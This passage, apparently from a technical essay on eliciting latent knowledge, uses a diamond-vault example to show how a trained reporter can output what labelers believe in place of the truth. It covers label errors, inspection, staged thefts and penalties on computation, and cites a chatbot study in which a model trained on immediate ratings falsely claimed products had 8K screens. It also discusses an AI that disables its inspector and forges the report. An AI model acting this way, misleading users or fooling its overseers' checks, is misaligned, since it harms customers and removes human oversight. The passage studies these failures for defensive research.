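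Later surveys treat perception as part of the safety problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes that good predictions alone don't establish that a world model is safe, because errors in observations can spread into decisions and persist through later updates. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that even a perfectly implemented verifier can give an illusion of safety if someone has forged the state it checks. The survey recommends recording where each fact about the scene came from and checking it against other sensors and earlier observations.

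*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and a symbolic abstraction of it together, and cites work in which researchers can measure the abstraction's error. Such a measure could replace δ in the bound above, but for the vault it would have to be the distance between the symbols and the true state. Like the leakage scores, the measure would be zero for the human simulator if people computed it from the labelers' answers.

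### The cost of allowing only human concepts

Restricting a program to concepts that people understand can make its predictions worse. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers already write adequate world models by hand for aircraft controllers and other systems whose environment they know or control, but doubt that this will work for the economy, ecosystems or human users. They accept that models that have to include people may involve a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. They suggest letting the model list everything a person might do and verifying safety in each case. This keeps the model readable, but the model no longer predicts what the person will do.

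In the vault example, 15 sagging screens rip overnight and 5 screens hold. Suppose the programmers provided no symbol for sagging. Even if the module correctly reports every theft, the program can only give each screen a 75% chance of ripping, so it loses an average of 0.56 nats per night over the 20 nights. A program with the symbol "screen sagging" would avoid this entire loss.

The programmers can easily add that symbol because everyone knows what sagging is, but they have no human concept to add for the electrical pattern. They could include an unnamed symbol, let training determine what it tracks, and let the program learn a rule for it. The forecasts would probably improve, but the program would then contain a variable that nobody can interpret. With enough of these variables, it would be no more readable than the predictor it replaced.

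It is hard to say how much is lost in practice. The missing-concept experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues used an artificial task, so it offers little guidance. The probabilistic programming researcher in the discussion of Wentworth's essay thinks the loss depends on the domain. Low-level visual patterns may be hard to capture in symbolic models, whereas the way furniture is assembled from parts may not be. This division suits the two-part design, which leaves the visual patterns to a network.

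Human concepts can also improve predictions if they match how the world works, as the rewritten door rule did for Andreoni and colleagues. Prescribed concepts make predictions worse when they leave out something that matters, and people are least able to notice the omission in areas they understand poorly.

Commercial pressure makes this harder for a general-purpose AI system. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write formally verified software but argues that doing this instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. A vault owner has less to lose, because a few familiar concepts cover nearly everything they want to predict.

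## Labels that separate the truth from what looks true

The same loss can favor the truth or the labelers' beliefs, depending on what the labelers have seen. One response to the human simulator is therefore to pay for better labels without changing the system or its loss. This only helps if the training data include nights when the video would mislead a person but the label is correct, because a human simulator incurs no loss on other nights.

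### Opening the vault afterwards

The inspector in the earlier example opened the vault every morning and wrote down what was on the pedestal. An inspector can see that the pedestal is empty without understanding how the theft happened, even if the attack exploited some unknown property of transistors. If such attacks occur during training, the inspector's labels reward the module for using any trace they leave in the sensor record, even one that nobody can interpret.

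Daily inspection is expensive, so suppose the inspector visits on a random 30% of nights and discovers 6 of the 20 hidden thefts. If engineers train on all the labels, the other 14 thefts are still labeled "safe" and the human simulator still has the lower loss. If they train only on the inspected nights, the labels favor the truthful module by a factor of 99^6, or about a trillion, so discarding the other 70% of the data helps here. The visits must be random, because an inspector who goes only when something looks wrong will miss thefts hidden by a perfect screen.

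Inspection also happens some time after the module reads the sensors. If the module reads them at midnight and a thief comes at three, the inspector labels the night "stolen" even though the module was right that nothing had been stolen by midnight. This error does little harm, because nothing in the midnight record predicts the theft, so no other module could fit the labels better by learning to reproduce the error.

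Surgery provides labels of this kind for medical scans. In *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning*, Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to find cancer on MRI scans of 75 men who later had their prostates removed. Some networks learned from outlines that radiologists had drawn on the scans. Others learned from pathologists' examinations of the removed organs, which software aligned with the scans. The researchers had used the pathology results to remove the radiologists' false alarms, so the remaining errors were mostly cancer that the radiologists had missed, as labelers would miss a hidden theft. In the test patients, the radiologists' outlines were on average about 68% as large as the pathologists', and 11% of the patients had significant cancer that no radiologist had outlined.

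The table gives the AUC for the best of four network designs:

| Labels used for training | 40 surgical patients, scored against pathologists | Second group of patients, scored against radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Pathologists | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| A neural network that outlines whole tumors on tissue images | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| The same network, labeling each pixel | 0.91 | 0.81 |

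Which training labels look better depends on who supplies the test labels. Across all four designs, the networks trained on pathology scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons against the pathologists' labels. In the second group, which was scored against radiologists' labels, they never scored higher. This pattern matches what the loss calculation predicts, but the pilot study provides only limited evidence, because the differences are small compared with the variation between patients and the two groups differed in more than their labels.

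The study also illustrates two limits of inspection. First, its labels exist only for men who had surgery, just as an inspector who goes only when something looks wrong labels only the suspicious cases. Second, a module can't learn to detect something that leaves no trace in its input. The researchers discarded tumors smaller than 250 cubic millimeters, most of which would have occupied only a few pixels on the scan.

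### Waiting for the outcome

People can also label in *hindsight*, after they have experienced the consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on shopping chatbots. Customers needed a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, and had to rely on the chatbot to learn which products had it. One chatbot was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, which reward it for raising customers' hopes. The other was trained on ratings given after customers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement. A model trained on the immediate ratings claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none of the three on offer did.

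The researchers then compared the chatbots in a study with 200 people. At the end of the conversation, participants rated the two about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they knew what they had bought, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

This supports later labels in general, but a chatbot's answers influence what customers believe, whereas the vault's labelers never see the module's output. The training also used a language model to play the customers and simulate the outcomes of their purchases. That was possible because the experimenters had a table of every product's true features, and nobody has such a table for the vault.

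Neither inspection nor hindsight helps if the tampering extends to the person who checks. Christiano and colleagues worry about a powerful AI that incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself. According to the Alignment Research Center, an experiment that another AI designs to reveal tampering could itself create the suspicious result it was meant to find. Calling a state suspicious only if a *short* experiment makes something look wrong could fail too. Suppose an AI can use 10N + 100 steps to tamper in a way that takes N steps to undo. Tampering that took 2,100 steps would need 200 steps to expose, while faking a suspicious result from scratch might take little more than 100, so the most thoroughly tampered vault would look the safest.

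### Asking the person who staged the theft

Inspection depends on real thefts, which are rare in a good vault. Engineers can have a trusted operator stage thefts, for example by taking the diamond behind a screen and labeling the night "stolen". As in the case of the operator who exploited vulnerability number 9, these labels penalize a module that copies an observer's beliefs.

Such labels don't rule out the improved human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues argue that a direct translator does no better on any staged night. If the predictor forecasts a reassuring video despite the trick, it must have worked the trick out. Since a person invented the trick, an equally capable reasoner restricted to human concepts can work it out too. If the predictor misses the trick, the direct translator has nothing to translate and is also wrong. The two reporters differ only on tampering that human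 concepts don't cover, which no operator can stage.

In the vault with a camera and a scale, a simulator can fit the operator labels only if it outputs what a well-informed person would conclude from the whole sensor record, including the weight. This requires a more capable simulator than one that uses only the video.

It also needs a lot of computing power, because a trick can be much harder to discover than to invent. Christiano and colleagues mention an operator who writes a text and encrypts it. An observer might need exponentially long to recover the text. Operators could similarly stage thefts that are easy to carry out but hard to deduce. Still, such a theft favors the truthful module only if that module has an easier way to detect it.

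### How much the worst case matters for a small system

If human thieves are the only danger, a module that draws every conclusion a well-informed person could draw from the full record is nearly as good as a truthful one, because thieves also plan using human concepts. The exceptions would be sensor faults that nobody understands, including any that a thief stumbles on.

The objection becomes serious when a capable planner chooses actions by their predicted outcomes, because its search can find tampering that no person would think of. A fixed symbol list doesn't prevent this, since after a transistor attack "diamond in room" is false whether or not the program has a symbol for transistors. But because the list is short, operators have fewer kinds of events to stage.

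Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* says its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano and colleagues study them because a method that relies on people outsmarting the AI could fail soon after AI systems reach human level, perhaps without warning. That risk justifies looking for something better than staged thefts before relying on a very capable system, but it doesn't justify skipping them in a small one. If Christiano and colleagues had to deploy a powerful AI today, they would use tricky staged inputs and a small set of extremely careful labels, along with other techniques, and they think this combination could plausibly work in straightforward cases.

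A small module is more likely to fail because staging leaves traces of its own. If the operators own three screens, the module may learn to recognise those three and still report "diamond in room: true" when a fourth screen hides the diamond's absence. It would then be a human simulator except when it saw one of the three screens. Varying the screens, the operators and the times of day makes this less likely, as does staging some nights when a screen goes up but the diamond stays.

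### Experts with AI assistance

AI systems could help people understand kinds of tampering that they can't yet understand. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge. *Iterated amplification* and *recursive reward modeling* break a difficult task into parts small enough for a person to check. An expert who had learned about the transistor flaw this way could stage the attack and label it correctly. A module that used only the old human concepts would get those labels wrong.

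Christiano and colleagues object that training a network to predict something may take much less computation than training an AI that can explain it to people. In their example, a system that explains why a protein folds as it does could need far more computation than one that only predicts its shape. If computation is limited, the expert may therefore never learn everything that the predictor has learned. A module that simulates the *assisted* expert would then fit every label and still miss tampering that relies on what the expert never learned.

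A more speculative plan, *imitative generalization*, is to search directly for the changes to people's understanding that would most improve their predictions. This could close the gap in knowledge, but the best model for prediction may have no concept of a diamond. In that case, people who adopted that model would predict the video very well but be unable to label "diamond in room".

Others have proposed training on labels of increasing quality and extrapolating to perfect ones. Labelers might first glance at the video, then study it for an hour, then study it with an AI assistant. The module would learn from all three sets of labels and then predict the judgment of a far more careful labeler. The Alignment Research Center replies that the module may learn to simulate a labeler who is better than any in the training data but can still be fooled. Tagging each label with its level of care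 doesn't solve this, because no training example shows what the module should output for a level that no labeler reached.

AI assistance that only saves work is much less speculative. In the prostate study, pathologists had no time to mark every gland on every slice of tissue, but a neural network could. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the network's outlines agreed closely with the pathologists', and that scan-reading networks trained on its outlines did about as well as those trained on the pathologists'. The network made the labels more complete, but it didn't label anything that pathologists don't understand.

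### Sensors the module never sees

Labelers can also get better evidence from sensors that engineers withhold from the module. Suppose the vault's owner installs a thermal camera for three months and shows its pictures to the labelers. The pictures reveal the screens, so the labelers write "stolen" for nights that look normal on video. The module sees only the video and the weight, so it has to use the weight to match these labels. The owner can return the thermal camera after training.

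The labels are then only as accurate as the thermal camera. If some thieves fool it too, the labelers write "safe" on those nights. A module that has learned which thefts the thermal camera detects will then fit the labels better than one that reports every theft. A human simulator could also predict the withheld readings, as in the earlier objection to extra sensors. The Alignment Research Center adds that a capable AI might notice the sensor or guess its position from what the developers did before, and that it doesn't have to be certain.

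Engineers might go further and train a model to predict any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, then show labelers the predicted readings of hundreds of sensors that nobody built. But every description in the training data belongs to a real sensor, so when the model is given a description of one that doesn't exist, it might predict the data that would appear if someone had entered a false description. Labelers would learn nothing about the diamond from that prediction.

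Labels can come from *hardened* sensors, which are harder to fool. For example, the owner could attach a chip to the diamond that holds a secret key and responds to coded flashes from a laser, which a picture of the diamond couldn't do. But a thief could pry the chip off and leave it on the pedestal, and the label would then indicate where the chip is instead of where the diamond is.

Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares sensors to Fermat's test for prime numbers. A number n passes the test for a base a if dividing a^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. Primes pass for every base they don't divide, and a large random number that passes is almost certainly prime. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every base that shares no factor with it. Someone who defines primes as numbers that pass the test and searches for one with a rare extra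 property may well find a composite number like 561. Similarly, a sensor that was right on every ordinary night can be wrong on the nights a thief or planner has selected. Extra sensors are therefore more useful for producing training labels than for providing guarantees.

### Training where the true state is known

In a simulator, engineers can read the true state directly from the program. They can generate a million nights with every kind of screen they can think of, and the program can label each night without anyone looking at the video. A human simulator is then penalized for every hidden theft. Andreoni and colleagues used labels of this kind in their two-room game.

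Getting the same behavior in a real vault is difficult. The Alignment Research Center doubts that anyone can build simulations realistic and varied enough to replace real data. Engineers will therefore want to add footage from real nights, which people must label and will sometimes label wrongly. A module could then report the true state when the image looks computer-generated and the labelers' belief when it looks real. This would fit every label in both sets, and a little camera noise might be enough to distinguish real images from simulated ones. Engineers could avoid rewarding this by using real nights only for pretraining, without labels, but then no label would correct the module's errors on real images.

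Some methods tested on language models separated data by source instead of by truth. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make a model classify statements as true or false when people can't supply reliable labels. Some methods learn from easy questions and are then applied to hard ones, while others use no labels. When the researchers mixed solutions to math problems with political claims, some of the methods without labels learned to distinguish math from politics instead of true from false. None of the methods worked reliably across all the tests. The researchers concede that the mixture was unrealistic because its two halves were so different, but simulated and real videos can also be very different.

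Liang and colleagues' chatbots are a more encouraging case. The one trained on simulated hindsight also served real people better, even though it had learned only from simulated customers. But the real customers faced the same kind of choice as the simulated ones, so the chatbot had little to adapt to.

A perception module's score on real data can hide the failure. The prostate networks trained on pathology scored lower on the second group of patients than on the first, which might mean that they transferred poorly, or only that radiologists supplied the second set of test labels. In the vault, if a module switched on real images to reporting what labelers would believe, labelers who watch the video would give it a perfect score. The switch could be detected only on real nights when the true state is known, such as nights with staged thefts.

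Simulators also leave out tampering that nobody knows how to program. A neural network trained on real recordings could generate more realistic nights, possibly including such tampering. But the network's internal state would represent each night in its own concepts, so engineers would have to solve ELK for the network before they could read off a label.

### How few wrong labels are enough

All of these schemes let some errors through, and just a handful may be enough to make training select the human simulator. Suppose a learning method favors the truthful module by a factor of 500 million in a Bayesian comparison, perhaps because that module is simpler. If the assumed label error rate is 1%, each hidden theft labeled "safe" favors the human simulator by a factor of 99. Four such labels give a combined factor of about 96 million, which is too small to outweigh the initial advantage, but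 a fifth raises it to 9.5 billion, which is more than enough.

In general, if the preference is worth a factor F and the program assumes an error rate ε, the human simulator wins when the number of wrong labels k satisfies

k > ln F / ln((1 − ε)/ε)

The total number of labels doesn't appear in this formula because the two modules predict all the other labels equally well. Five wrong labels have the same effect among a million nights as among a thousand. Only hidden thefts with *correct* labels count in the truthful module's favor, so k is the surplus of wrong labels over correct ones on such nights. Assuming a higher error rate helps somewhat, since at ε = 20% it takes 15 wrong labels instead of five, but each correct label also counts for less.

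Real training is less exact than this. A network may never fit five odd labels if training is short, and longer training may only make it memorize those five nights without changing its output on other nights.

Researchers disagree about how serious a problem label errors are. According to Christiano and colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky has treated them as a main obstacle, because the best predictor of the labels will always involve the person who gives them. Christiano and colleagues consider errors more manageable than the tie between the truth and what labelers would believe, which remains when every label is correct. A learning method that reliably broke this tie in favor of the truth would also tolerate some errors.

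The tolerable error rate then depends on how many labels the method needs. If 10,000 are enough to learn an honest reporter, Christiano and colleagues consider any rate well below 1 in 10,000 tolerable. With a billion labels, the rate would have to be around 1 in a billion. A module with two symbols should need far fewer labels than a reporter that answers any question, so its developers can check each one more carefully. But learning from fewer labels can also lead the module to report what labelers would believe, if the shortcut is to reuse parts of the network that already model people.

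### Making errors less harmful

Christiano and colleagues propose several ways to tolerate or remove errors but haven't tested them. One is to penalize an answer only when people are confident it is wrong. For each answer, the system generates an alternative. The answer gets a loss of 1 if a person judges it unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. In the vault, this helps on nights when the picture is blurred and the labelers would otherwise have to guess. It doesn't help with a perfect screen, because the labelers would then confidently penalize the true answer.

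The rule is also hard to apply to probabilities. If the diamond is there, giving it a 10% chance of being there isn't unambiguously wrong on any single night. Christiano and colleagues suggest drawing many definite answers from the module. A module that gives the diamond a 10% chance would then answer "gone" nine times out of ten, and people could judge each answer.

For confident mistakes, Christiano and colleagues propose an AI *critic* that points out how a label might be wrong. If the critic raises the possibility of a screen, the labelers can decline to label the night. This should be easier than full translation for an AI that can predict both the truth and people's judgments. But the video can never rule out a perfect screen, so a thorough critic would leave the labelers with no confident "safe" labels unless it could also direct them to evidence that settles the matter, such as the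 scale. Christiano and colleagues accept that labelers may often abstain, provided that enough confident cases remain. They also warn that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might be able to make people doubt anything, so the critic would need safeguards.

The last proposal is to search for the few labels that do the most damage. *Influence functions* estimate from the loss gradients how a network's output on one input would change if a particular training example were removed. Engineers could stage a few thefts behind screens, keep them out of the training data, and rank the training labels by how strongly they push the module toward "diamond in room: true" on those nights. Hidden thefts in the training data that were labeled "safe" should rank near the top. The engineers could then drop those labels or correct them using the weight readings.

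This works best when errors are rare and resemble something the engineers can stage. If hundreds of hidden thefts have wrong labels, removing any one of them changes little, so each may look unimportant. If the thieves use a method the engineers never thought of, the staged nights may not reveal which labels are wrong.

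## Training objectives that treat labels as evidence instead of truth

However carefully engineers collect labels, labelers will mark some hidden thefts "safe". The vault's simple program can match such a label only if the perception module outputs a false symbol. Engineers could keep the labels and change what the system has to explain.

### Putting the labeler into the program

The state of the vault affects what the camera records, a labeler forms a belief from the recording, and the belief leads to a label. If *b* stands for the belief, a program can represent the whole chain:

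P(l | s) = Σ_o Σ_b P(o | s) · P(b | o) · P(l | b)

In the vault example, this takes one new rule. When a screen is up, labelers see a diamond and write "safe", whatever is on the pedestal. On the 20 nights with a hidden theft, the truthful module can then report "diamond in room: false" and "camera blocked: true", and the program still gives "safe" a probability of 0.99. The truthful module's loss drops from 0.102 to 0.010 nats per night, the same as the human simulator's.

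Training no longer penalizes reporting the true state, but it doesn't favor it either. Three of the four combinations of symbol values now lead to "safe", so by the counting rule for reasoning shortcuts, 3³ = 27 maps fit every label.

The new rule can also be wrong. Suppose labelers notice a clumsy screen and write "stolen", although the program is built on the assumption that screens always fool them. A truthful report then adds 4.6 nats to the loss on each of those nights, and the module can avoid the penalty by reporting that there is no screen.

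Even a perfect rule has a catch. The module already receives the video. If the program also contains an accurate model of how people judge videos, the label adds no information about the pedestal:

P(s | o, l) = P(s | o)

Labels still provide vocabulary by connecting the word "diamond" with a certain appearance on ordinary nights. But evidence that a thief has been at work behind a screen has to come from a source other than the labels.

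### Three labelers and one camera

Engineers could try to estimate how often labelers err instead of assuming a rate. Statisticians have a standard method for this, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It needs several labelers per case but no correct answers. Each labeler has a table of error rates, showing how often that person writes each label in each true state. The method starts from a rough guess about the states, such as the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

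1. Use the current guess about the states to estimate each labeler's error rates and how common each state is.
2. Use those rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each state in each case.

It stops when the numbers settle. Labelers who often disagree with the others end up with less influence.

The second step multiplies the labelers' probabilities, which is correct only if their errors are *conditionally independent*. This means that, for a given true state, one labeler's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

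Suppose three labelers each make mistakes on 10% of nights, independently. All three are wrong together on 0.1³ = 0.1% of nights. Now suppose they all watch the same camera, and a thief forges its picture on 2% of nights. If the forgery fools everyone, all three are wrong together on at least 2% of nights, or at least 20 times as often.

If thefts happen on 12% of nights, someone who sees three "safe" labels and assumes independent errors would calculate a chance of about 1 in 5,300 that the diamond is gone. With the forged camera, the chance is about 1 in 33.

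The method can't detect forgeries from the labels, because it estimates error rates from disagreements and a forgery produces none. Three people giving yes-or-no labels can produce eight patterns, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: how common thefts are, and two error rates for each person. An unknown forgery rate would make eight, too many for seven numbers to determine. Five labelers would supply more numbers, which might show that unanimous nights are more common than the model predicts. But the cause could be either forged pictures or unusually clear ones.

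### Why labels cannot separate errors from facts

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a more general result in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). An observer can't infer what a person wants from behavior alone, because behavior depends on both the person's goals and how well they pursue them, and many combinations of the two produce the same behavior. A person who skillfully pursues a goal acts exactly like one who pursues the opposite goal and always chooses the worst option. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as any explanation can be.

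Facts and labeling errors combine in the same way. In the vault, labelers wrote "safe" on 900 nights and "stolen" on 100, and each of these accounts fits perfectly:

| Assumed facts | Assumed labelers |
|---|---|
| The diamond was there on the 900 "safe" nights | Never wrong |
| The diamond was there on 880 of them | Fooled by 20 screens |
| The diamond was there only on the 100 "stolen" nights | Always wrong |
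| Any history at all | Write labels without regard to the vault |

Most people would immediately reject the last two accounts because of what they already know about people, but the labels don't rule those accounts out. The labels also don't favor the second account, which is the true one, over the first. If engineers let training adjust the labeler model freely, training can settle on any of the four accounts.

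*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines what stays uncertain when the labeler model is known exactly. It deals with people who evaluate an AI's behavior from partial observations. One map, ℰ, turns each possible standard of evaluation into the feedback people would give, and another map, Λ, turns it into the evaluation they would give if they knew everything. The belief model is *complete* if every difference that leaves the feedback unchanged also leaves the true evaluation unchanged:

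ker(ℰ) ∩ 𝒱 ⊆ ker(Λ) ∩ 𝒱

Here 𝒱 contains the possibilities the model allows, and the kernel of a map, written ker, contains the differences the map reduces to zero. The vault fails the corresponding test because replacing a quiet night with a perfectly hidden theft changes whether the diamond is there but not the label.

The vault's owner is still better off than someone trying to infer preferences, because a scale can weigh what is on a pedestal, while no instrument directly measures a person's goals.

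### Making the program explain every sensor

The obvious next step is to require the program to account for the weight readings as well as the label. Training then maximizes the probability of everything in the record:

log P(x, l) = log Σ_s P(s) · P(x | s) · P(l | o)

The label depends only on the video, so its term is the same for every state *s*. The sensors alone therefore determine which state best explains the night, and the module learns to output the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to each state. This is a stricter test than the reconstruction remedy for shortcuts, because rules that people wrote must reproduce the readings, whereas the second network used in reconstruction could learn any code.

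Take a night when the video shows a diamond and the scale shows zero. As before, 88% of nights are quiet and 2% have a hidden theft. Suppose the scale is right 99% of the time:

| Explanation | How common | Probability of a zero reading | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, no screen | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.0088 |
| Diamond gone, screen up | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.0198 |

The module should report a 69% chance of theft. A second reading with an independent error would raise the chance to 99.6%. But a jammed scale shows zero every time, so repeated readings from one scale can share an error, just as three labelers with one camera can.

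As with the weight predictions discussed earlier, this penalizes a human simulator unless the thief leaves a stone of the right weight.

Flawed rules can distort the symbols, as with the stone, and they do more damage when the program has to predict images. A camera frame might have a million pixels, and the diamond covers only a few of them. Suppose the program's rules for light are slightly wrong, and setting "diamond in room" to the wrong value happens to improve the prediction of each pixel by 0.00001 nats. That adds up to 10 nats per frame, more than the module would lose by contradicting two labels. So the program would need good rules even for shadows and dust.

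### A system that learns symbols without labels

The *Apperception Engine* is the extreme case of this approach because it learns both the symbols and the rules from sensor data, without labels. In *Making sense of raw input*, Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021) combined it with a small neural network whose weights are all 0 or 1. Binary weights let them write the network as a logic program and search for the weights and the rules together.

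The system looks for the combination with the highest score. The score falls by one bit for each element of the rules and starting conditions. It also falls when the network puts many different inputs in the same class, because a class that covers every input doesn't help predict any specific one.

Evans and colleagues illustrate this with the sequence *ababab*. The system never sees the letters. It sees pairs of bits, where 00 or 01 stands for *a* and 10 or 11 stands for *b*. Two theories compete:

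| Theory | Cost of the rules | Cost of predicting six inputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, *p* and *q*, that alternate | 5 | 6 × log₂ 2 = 6 | −11 |
| One class, and nothing ever changes | 1 | 6 × log₂ 4 = 12 | −13 |

The alternating theory needs more rules but predicts each input more precisely. After four inputs, the two theories would have tied at −9. Each further input lowers the lazy theory's score by one more bit.

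In a harder test, the system had to explain sequences of handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous. A network already trained on other researchers' labeled digits supplied the candidate digits for each image. The network rated one image as more likely a 6 than a 1, but the system chose 1 because a short rule then explained the whole sequence. A vault program might similarly reject a video that shows the diamond in place if the other sensor readings fit a theft better. But the preference for short theories can also favor a false one. "The diamond never moves" is a very short theory, and a single odd reading may not justify a longer one.

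The most relevant test used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a man pushes blocks around a grid. The input was a series of noisy, black-and-white, 20-by-20-pixel images, with the player's moves. Evans and colleagues gave the system the grid and the number of kinds of object, and allowed it 48 hours for each of ten short games. In three of them, it found rules that predicted the rest of the game perfectly. The researchers inspected these three sets of rules and found that one was correct for every possible Sokoban map. The neural networks they used for comparison never reached full accuracy, even with many more examples.

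This is impressive for so little data, but seven of the ten games didn't contain enough information. A 20-pixel image with known grid lines is also much simpler than footage from a vault camera.

### Which symbol deserves the name

For *ababab*, the system calls its classes *p* and *q*, and swapping the names would change nothing. In Sokoban, it sorts the images into types v1 and v2. A person can tell from the rules which type is the man, because that type moves when the player presses a key.

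The book chapter *Apperception*, which describes the same system, argues for taking this way of naming seriously because a symbol gets its meaning from its place among the other symbols. On this view, a network can label the right pictures "dog" without grasping what a dog is, because it doesn't connect "dog" with "mammal" or "not a cat".

In the vault example, a symbol's place in the theory matters more than its agreement with the labels. Suppose a system learns a theory of the vault from the video, the scale and the labels together. A good theory would probably need one symbol that determines the weight and another that determines what labelers write. Someone then has to decide which symbol to call "diamond in room". Choosing the one that agrees best with the labels would be a mistake, because the symbol for the labelers' belief matches all 1,000 labels, while the symbol for the diamond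 matches only 980.

The better test is to look at what each symbol does in the rules. The diamond symbol should affect the scale and stay the same when a screen goes up. An advantage of the two-part design is that people write the program in advance and so impose these roles. But the roles are only as specific as the rules. "Something with the diamond's weight is on the pedestal" has the same role as "diamond in room" until someone adds a rule that treats a diamond and a stone differently.

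### Telling the module who judged

Engineers can also keep a simple objective and give the module a description of whoever produced each label. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. During training, each example comes with a description of its evaluator, including the evaluator's flaws. After training, the user describes a better evaluator than any the model has encountered.

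In one experiment, the model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for rejecting it and a reward of *s* for agreeing with it. The number *s* represented how much the evaluator liked agreement, and it ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. One group of models got an accurate description of *s* with each problem, another got a randomly shuffled description, and a third got none. Harris and colleagues then tested them with a description they had never used in training, of an evaluator who gives no credit for agreement:

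| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Accurate descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The last row averages nine training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Six learned to follow the description and three kept agreeing with the user, so the results vary widely.

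The test also differed less from training than it may seem. Whenever *s* was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward than accepting it, so the model had many training examples that rewarded honesty and had to continue that pattern in the test. If the values of *s* were evenly spread, a model without descriptions got the same average reward for accepting a wrong answer as for rejecting it, which would explain why it didn't improve.

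The other experiment had no such examples. Harris and colleagues trained a model on political articles with four known slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then asked for an "unbiased" one. An AI grader rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed when training included descriptions, compared with 49.8% without them and 49.4% when they were shuffled. Before any of this training, the model scored 82.0%, although it also refused more requests. So the descriptions offset part of the damage from the slanted articles. Harris and colleagues warn that the grader and the model that wrote the articles are from the same model family, which may have affected the scores.

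For the vault, the safest way to use this idea requires no extrapolation. The inspector who visited on a random 30% of nights found 6 of the 20 hidden thefts. Engineers can tag each label "video only" or "inspected", train on all 1,000 nights, and then always ask for the "inspected" answer. The module then learns from the 14 wrong labels how people judge videos, and those labels no longer count against a truthful answer. The 6 correct labels still favor a truthful answer by a factor of a trillion, as before, and engineers don't have to discard the other 700 nights.

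Asking for an evaluator better than the inspector is riskier. The Alignment Research Center's objection to extrapolating from labelers of increasing quality applies here. The Center also warns that the model may treat a tag that never occurred in training as a mistake, much as a clerk might read "250%" as a typing error. Harris and colleagues hope that a language model already has a concept of an ideal evaluator from its earlier training. That is plausible for fairness and arithmetic, which people often write about, but a module that has processed only video and weight readings has no such concept.

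### Penalties on how the module computes its answer

The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers only training strategies that depend solely on a system's behavior. Christiano and colleagues had already considered adding a *regularizer*, a penalty on some property of the computation behind a reporter's answers, which could favor one of two reporters that give the same answers in training.

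One candidate objective penalizes complexity. A human simulator has to model how people think, including how their concepts relate to one another, while a direct translator only has to define each concept in the predictor's terms. The counterexample is again a very large predictor. If it represents people in a room as patterns in physical fields, for instance, the definitions can become longer than the entire model of human thinking.

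The small vault is a more favorable case for the truthful module because it can rely on the scale. The penalty might even select that module despite some wrong labels. The 20 hidden thefts labeled "safe" favor the human simulator by 20 × log₂ 99 ≈ 133 bits. If the simulator's description is at least that much longer than the truthful module's, a strict preference for short descriptions still selects the truthful one. The simulator's image recogniser surely needs more than 133 extra bits. But with a million nights and the same rate of theft, the wrong labels favor the simulator by about 133,000 bits, while the difference in description length stays the same. Real penalties, such as shrinking the network's weights or stopping training early, also measure description length only loosely.

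A penalty on *computation* is meant to favor a direct translator, which can look up what the predictor has already worked out, over a human simulator, which has to reason through the human model for every question. Christiano and colleagues consider this penalty more promising, but it fails in the same way if the reasoning needed in training is easy. Harder cases, such as a scene with an encrypted message, don't necessarily help, because both reporters may fail on them.

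A perception module trained from scratch has no predictor whose work it could reuse, so a truthful module must do all its own reasoning, and a penalty on computation would count all of it. An ordinary network also does the same amount of computation on every input, so either the penalty would have to apply to the network's size, which would make it much like a penalty on complexity, or the network would need a way to stop early.

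Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. In the example of the thief whose screen later rips, a direct translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft, but a human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the video will reveal it.

Their counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he controls the camera, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but it's not yet certain whether he will steal it. A reporter under pressure to answer early can answer "safe" at that point.

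This penalty would do harm if applied carelessly to a perception module. In the original vault, the video is the predictor's output, so it comes last. A perception module receives the video as input, so penalizing reliance on late variables would push its "diamond in room" report toward whatever the raw picture shows. The penalty makes sense only for a module that also predicts the future, such as the one that learned to report at midnight what labelers would believe in the morning. It would discourage that module from basing its report on its forecast of whether the screen will rip. But if the screen is already sagging at midnight, the forecast takes little computation, and the penalty has little effect.

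The Alignment Research Center also discusses penalizing abrupt changes in answers. Suppose a thief puts up a screen in one second, then halves the time on each new attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two camera frames. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator reports a theft on each of the first nine but reports that all is well on the tenth.

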